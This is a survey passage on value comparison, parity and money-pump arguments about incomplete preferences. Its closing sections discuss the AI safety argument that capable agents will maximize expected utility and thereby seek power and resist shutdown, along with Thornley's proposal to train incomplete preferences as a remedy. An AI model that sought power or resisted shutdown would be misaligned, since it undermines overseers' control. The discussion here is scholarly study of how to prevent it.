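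Messerli and Reuter also tested whether people regard the options in hard cases as incomparable. Suppose Steve would choose law over art if it came with two extra holidays, while Sandra would need six. They reason that if law and art are incomparable, Steve must be choosing law for the sake of the holidays, so people who care more about holidays should need fewer of them. If the careers are roughly comparable, the number needed should mainly reflect how rough the comparison is, and how much someone cares about holidays should make little difference. They conclude that the results fit rough equality or parity better than incomparability.

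This test is less decisive than it looks, because rough comparability also seems to predict that people who care more about holidays need fewer of them. Suppose law has to improve by 12 units to be better than art, and a holiday is worth six units to Steve and two to Sandra. Steve then needs two holidays and Sandra needs six, even though the comparison is equally rough for both. Messerli and Reuter get a different prediction only if they assume that the roughness varies a lot between people, or that it tends to be greater for people who care more about holidays.

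### Worsenings and neutral changes

Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024) show in *Small amendment arguments* that a small worsening of the law career, or a neutral change to it, can be used instead of an improvement to argue against completeness, but that each needs a different form of transitivity.

To illustrate a worsening, they adapt Raz's choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Someone prefers neither career, and does not prefer the clarinettist's career even to a slightly less successful career in law. If she were indifferent between the original two, she ought to prefer the clarinettist's career to the worse legal one, by *IP-transitivity*, which requires anyone who is indifferent between x and y and prefers y to z to prefer x to z.

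In their example of a neutral change, a music lover is indifferent between two Bob Dylan concerts. She prefers the second to a performance of *Tristan und Isolde*, because Dylan sang a particular song that night, but has no preference between the first concert and the opera. *II-transitivity* says that if someone is indifferent between x and y and between y and z, she must be indifferent between x and z. So if she were indifferent between the first concert and the opera, she would also have to be indifferent between the second concert and the opera, but she prefers the concert.

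The neutral version is the weakest of these arguments. The music lover is indifferent between the two concerts and prefers the second to the opera, so by IP-transitivity she should also prefer the first to the opera. She does not, so she violates transitivity even if her preferences have gaps. Someone who accepts transitivity in full has to reject the example. The versions with improvements and worsenings do not have this problem.

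van Hees and colleagues also show that a weaker requirement is enough to prove that there is a gap somewhere, without saying where. *Suzumura consistency*, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, applies to chains in which a person ranks each item at least as high as the next. It forbids her to prefer the last item to the first. Suppose that someone has the hard-case preferences and is indifferent between the plain law career and the philosophy career. If she also ranked philosophy at least as high as the improved law career, there would be a chain from plain law through philosophy to improved law, and she prefers improved law to plain law. So she must have a gap between philosophy and improved law. If she is not indifferent between the original careers, the gap is between those two.

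van Hees and colleagues suggest that most philosophers who are interested in incomplete rankings do not need to know which pair has the gap, but they make an exception for those who want to establish a fourth value relation. The exception seems unnecessary. Chang needs only one pair that stands in none of the standard relations, and she could try the chaining argument on both.

Suzumura consistency may also avoid the conflict between reasons. A person who violates it can lose money even if she only ever swaps an option for one she ranks at least as high. A person who satisfies it cannot lose money this way, even if her preferences have gaps, as long as she refuses to trade across them. A money pump could then support Suzumura consistency without counting against the hard-case preferences. Money pumps against incomplete preferences, such as Martin Peterson's, assume that it is always permissible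 to swap two options when one has no preference between them, and this defense works only if that assumption is false.

Someone who also rejects Suzumura consistency can have the hard-case preferences and a complete ranking. She is indifferent between the philosophy career and each of the law careers, and prefers the improved law career to the plain one. Her strict preferences form no cycle, since she has only one. Offered all three careers, she has two best choices, the improved law career and the philosophy career, because she ranks each at least as high as the other two options. If her ranking has gaps instead, no career is best in this sense, though she can still choose one to which she prefers no other.

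van Hees and colleagues therefore deny that small changes need cause any problem for rational choice. They even suggest that there may be a problem only if the ranking is complete, and a complete ranking that includes the hard-case preferences does have to violate transitivity. An observer who knows only that someone has these preferences cannot tell whether she has gaps or intransitive indifference. Chang's taster is in a similar position when she adds whipped cream to the pie to find out whether it was as good as the sorbet. Her verdict rules out equality only if she already accepts that an improvement to one of two equally good desserts would make it the better one.

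## Money pumps, incomplete preferences and coherence arguments

Someone who thinks that careers in law and philosophy are on a par seems to have no reason to prefer either one or to be indifferent between them, so one might expect her preferences to be incomplete. If so, a money pump that shows that incomplete preferences are irrational also threatens parity. But philosophers who accept parity disagree about which attitude it calls for.

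Chang thinks parity calls for a fourth attitude, alongside preferring one option, preferring the other and being indifferent. Decision theorists who give up completeness usually turn to partial orderings, which rank some pairs of options and leave others unranked. Chang objects that a partial ordering misses the fourth attitude because it leaves options on a par unranked, just as it does incomparable ones.

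### Parity as permission to prefer either

Joshua Gert suggested in 2004 that claims about value are claims about which preferences are rational. One option is better than another if any rational person must prefer it. But some preferences are permissible without being mandatory, and this leaves room for parity. Wlodek Rabinowicz (2008) developed the idea by considering all the preference orderings that a rational person may have. On his account, two options are

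- *equally good* if every permissible ordering is indifferent between them,
- *on a par* if one permissible ordering ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher, and
- *incomparable* if every permissible ordering has a gap between them.

One option is *better* than another if every permissible ordering ranks it higher. Suppose that a rational person may rank the careers in any of these three ways, from best to worst:

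1. law plus $1,000, law, philosophy
2. law plus $1,000, philosophy, law
3. philosophy, law plus $1,000, law

The improved law career is better than the plain one because it ranks higher in every ordering. Philosophy is on a par with both law careers because each of them ranks above it in at least one ordering and below it in another. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument, yet all three orderings are complete. On Rabinowicz's view, some careers would be on a par even if everyone had complete preferences.

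Incomplete preferences do not imply parity either. A person's preferences may be incomplete because two options are incomparable, because it is indeterminate which is better, or because she has not made up her mind.

Gert's own model gave each option a range of permissible strengths of preference, and counted one option as better than another only if its whole range lay above the other's. Rabinowicz shows this cannot be right. Suppose $1,000 improves each career without making it better than the other. The range for improved law must then lie entirely above the range for law, and likewise for philosophy. But whichever plain career has the range that reaches higher, the range for its improved version lies entirely above both plain careers' ranges. That makes the improved version better than both careers, which contradicts the supposition.

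Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, also rejects a repaired version, on which two options are on a par only if one range extends beyond the other at both ends. Suppose apple, orange and pineapple juice are equally hard to rank for taste. A mixture of any two might taste better than either of them but not better than the third. Ranges cannot represent this, because the three ranges would have to sit one inside another, and anything better than both the widest and the narrowest would also be better than the one in between.

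Chang also rejects Gert's starting point. She argues that how two things compare is a separate question from how to respond to them in choosing. If "better" simply meant "to be chosen, on pain of making a mistake", the view that someone may choose a good enough option over a better one would be a contradiction, and she doubts that a definition can refute that view.

A further difficulty concerns what a preference is. If preferring law involves judging that law is better, then two people with opposite preferences between careers on a par both make false judgments, and it is hard to see how false judgments could be permissible. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Values Compared*, accepts that his analysis does not work on this understanding of preference, and treats preferences as dispositions to choose. In *Value relations revisited* (2012), he reinterprets preference to meet several objections.

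### Peterson's money pump

Peterson (2007), in *Parity, Clumpiness and Rational Choice*, argues against parity without first assuming that it involves incomplete preferences. His central premise is that value guides choice. If one option is better than another, we must not choose the worse one, and if two options are equally good or on a par, we may choose either.

On this premise, someone with the improved law career may swap it for philosophy and then philosophy for plain law, as in the pump against PI-transitivity, even though the two swaps together cost her $1,000.

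A possible reply is that none of Rabinowicz's three orderings supports both swaps. Someone with the first or second ordering refuses to give up improved law for philosophy, and someone with the third refuses to give up philosophy for plain law. A person loses the money only if she changes orderings between the swaps. So although each swap is permissible for someone, it does not follow that one person with settled preferences may make both.

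The pump also allows the agent to end up worse off without forcing her to. If she stops after the first swap, the trader has only exchanged one career for another, which may not benefit him. Gustafsson therefore considers such *non-forcing* pumps implausible as schemes of exploitation. He adds that Peterson needs an agent who considers each swap without thinking about the next. *Clumps and Pumps*, a reply to Peterson, explains that the offers come as a surprise to the agent because otherwise it might be irrational for her to start trading. This violates Gustafsson's condition that the agent must know all the offers in advance.

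### Can an earlier choice rule out a later one?

Chang noticed this pump in 1997, and in 2005 she used it to argue *for* parity. She says that someone who has given up improved law for philosophy may no longer swap philosophy for plain law, though the swap would have been permissible if she had never had the better offer. If options are equally good, a person may choose either regardless of her other choices, because no series of swaps among them can leave her worse off. If they are incomparable, there is no rational answer about which to choose. On this view, only parity makes either choice permissible subject to her other choices.

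On Chang's later account of commitment, someone who commits herself to philosophy gains a new reason that can make it the better choice. She then refuses the second swap because she prefers what she has. But people can also choose a career without committing themselves to it, in which case they gain no such reason and the second swap remains open.

Chang now seems willing to accept this result. The designer in her 2022 example, who goes back to banking without the bonus, does what Chang prohibited in 2005. Commitment therefore blocks the trades only for people who commit themselves. For everyone else, Chang has to deny that the loss is a sign of irrationality.

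### Gustafsson's case for completeness

Gustafsson agrees that a person can resist the two-swap pump by looking ahead. If she has the improved law career, she can see that giving it up will leave her to choose between philosophy and plain law, and that she might choose either. The first swap may leave her with something worse and cannot get her anything she prefers, so she should refuse it. Gustafsson then constructs a longer pump that exploits this caution.

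Suppose that she has the plain law career and can keep it by refusing four offers in a row. She knows them all in advance, and accepting any one of them ends the series:

1. the law career with $1,000 less
2. the law career with $2,000 less
3. the philosophy career
4. the philosophy career with $1,000 less

This assumes that these sums are too small to settle the choice between law and philosophy. At the fourth offer she would be choosing between law at full pay and philosophy at reduced pay, and might choose either. So if she is cautious, she accepts the third offer, because accepting guarantees philosophy at full pay, while refusing might leave her with philosophy at reduced pay and cannot lead to anything she prefers to that guaranteed outcome.

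At the second offer, she therefore expects that refusing will lead to philosophy. She has no preference between that and law with $2,000 less, so she might choose either. Refusing the first offer might therefore cost her $2,000, and cannot lead to anything she prefers to law with $1,000 less. So she accepts the first offer and pays $1,000 for a career she could have kept for free. Unlike in Peterson's pump, she has no rational way to refuse.

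The argument depends on the requirement to be cautious. Gustafsson supports it by asking what goes wrong when someone gives up an option and later chooses a worse version of it. He thinks that an irrational series of choices must contain at least one irrational choice. The last choice was not irrational, because the better option was no longer available and the person had no preference between those that remained. So the mistake was to give up the better option. Whether that choice was rational cannot depend on what she does later, so it would have been a mistake even if she had then chosen differently.

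Gustafsson responds to the objection that completeness is too demanding because nobody has an opinion about every possible pair of options. He argues that a person needs only a way of reaching a ranking when the question comes up, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums.

If his pump works, rationality requires completeness, which the preference version of the small-improvement argument denies. That argument is valid, so one of its premises would have to be false. The pump would also count against Chang's fourth attitude, because it would work equally well whether a person has a gap or a fourth attitude, as long as small losses do not settle her choice. But if Rabinowicz's analysis is correct, the pump would not threaten parity itself, because each person could then rank the careers completely in one of several permissible ways.

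### Remembering what one has turned down

Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, defends incomplete preferences with a rule: never choose an option you like less than one you have already turned down. Someone who follows this rule would not take philosophy at reduced pay at the fourth offer, because she has just refused it at full pay. Nor would she take the $2,000 loss at the second offer after refusing the $1,000 loss at the first. If she refuses the first offer, she will therefore end up with either law or philosophy at full pay. She prefers law at full pay to law with $1,000 less, and she does not think philosophy at full pay is worse than law with $1,000 less, so the same caution that made her pay now requires her to refuse the first offer.

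Thornley also argues that the rule never makes the agent act against her preferences, provided she looks ahead and her preferences are transitive. Suppose the rule forbids an option because she has turned down something better, and she prefers the forbidden option to the only one left. By transitivity, the remaining option is also worse than what she turned down. Since she looks ahead, she would have foreseen ending up with something worse and would not have turned down the better option.

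Gustafsson had already objected to rules of this kind. When the fourth offer arrives, she can no longer choose philosophy at full pay, and having refused it is a sunk cost. She has no preference between the two remaining options, so he does not see why choosing either would be irrational.

The past sometimes does seem to matter, as in an example from the economist Mark Machina. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin than simply give the treat to either of them, and when Abigail wins the toss, the mother prefers that Abigail get it. Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, and that Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly. Nothing similar seems to distinguish the outcomes in the money pump, unless the person cares about sticking to her earlier choices for their own sake, which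 Gustafsson thinks is irrational.

This objection shows at most that rationality does not require anyone to follow Thornley's rule. A person might still follow it, and know that she will. Gustafsson has to say that even she must be cautious at the third offer, and he admits that this may seem puzzling. He replies that the argument for caution assumes nothing about what she expects to do. This is the least convincing part of his case, because if she is certain that she will not take philosophy at reduced pay, she has nothing to guard against.

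### Will capable agents maximize expected utility?

A similar dispute in AI safety concerns how advanced AI agents will behave. An agent *maximizes expected utility* if it chooses as if it had given every outcome a number and picked the option with the highest probability-weighted average. According to *coherence arguments*, sufficiently capable agents will do this, because any other agent is liable to choose strategies that are worse by its own standards. Many people who accept this prediction also expect such agents to seek power and resist shutdown.

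*Math for AI safety* (2026) gives a recent version of the coherence argument. It starts from the money pump against cyclic preferences and suggests that competition may therefore favor agents that behave as though they were maximizing something. This reasoning applies to cycles, but an agent's preferences can be incomplete without being cyclic.

Thornley makes the same complaint about the theorems that people cite in support of coherence arguments. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit the expected-utility model if and only if they satisfy four axioms, one of which is completeness. Their theorem includes no claim about exploitation or bad strategies. The Complete Class Theorem does concern bad strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Money-pump arguments are meant to fill this gap, but they need further assumptions, such as that the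 agent will not follow Thornley's rule. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms rely on completeness, so they fail if his money pump for completeness fails.

The prediction is harder to defend than Gustafsson's own conclusion, because it is about what AI agents will do, not what rationality requires. Even if he is right that nobody is rationally required to follow Thornley's rule, engineers could build an agent that follows it, or training could produce one.

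In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proposes training AI agents to have incomplete preferences so that they stay useful without resisting shutdown. That would be difficult if such agents tended to complete their preferences.

John Wentworth and David Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) argues that they would. In its example, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. They both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. They will therefore never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

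Both can gain by signing a contract in advance. John agrees to allow swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees to allow swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. They let chance decide whether each promise takes effect, with probabilities that leave them as likely as before to end up with anchovy. The only change is that they get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that any agent with this pattern of preferences has an incentive to complete them. The hard-case preferences have the same pattern, with improved law as pepperoni, plain law as mushroom, and philosophy as anchovy.

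Whether a single agent should want this change depends on how it ought to compare gambles when its preferences have gaps. Suppose that a coin toss has put a law job in one envelope and a philosophy job in the other, and someone adds $1,000 to the first envelope. Each envelope gives you an even chance of either job, but the first also gives you $1,000, so *Stochastic Dominance* requires you to prefer it. Yet whichever way the coin fell, you would have no preference between what is actually in the two envelopes, so *Statewise Maximality* allows you not to prefer the first. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend Stochastic Dominance in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. If they are right, an agent that would otherwise refuse every swap between options its preferences leave unranked should prefer the gamble that Wentworth and Lorell offer it.

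But an agent need not refuse such swaps. Thornley's rule would let it move from plain law to philosophy and then to improved law, but not the reverse. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen proves that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid strictly dominated strategies, contrary to what Wentworth and Lorell claim. His agents could therefore get the benefit of the contract by planning ahead, without filling the gaps in their preferences.

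Critics worry that an agent with incomplete preferences may, after enough choices, behave as if its preferences were complete, because each option it turns down rules out everything worse. They call this *trammelling*. A reader of Petersen's post objected that his proposal only moves this effect to the beginning, when the agent settles on a plan. That may be true of the agent's behavior once it has a plan. But it could have settled on a different plan, and a slightly better salary in one career might not have changed which plans it was willing to adopt.

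Researchers have also begun to test the preferences of language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) call preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), they found that larger models largely satisfy the expected-utility axioms, though sometimes with unappealing goals.

Such results are weak evidence of completeness if the model must always choose one of two outcomes. A consistent choice then looks like a preference and an even split looks like indifference, so no answer would reveal a gap. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes the human data used to align AI systems for the same reason, since people generally have to pick one of two alternatives and cannot say that the two are incomparable. Savage's small bonus would be a better test. If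 a model reliably chooses an improved outcome over the original, but splits evenly between each of them and some third outcome, it is not indifferent in the way expected-utility theory requires.
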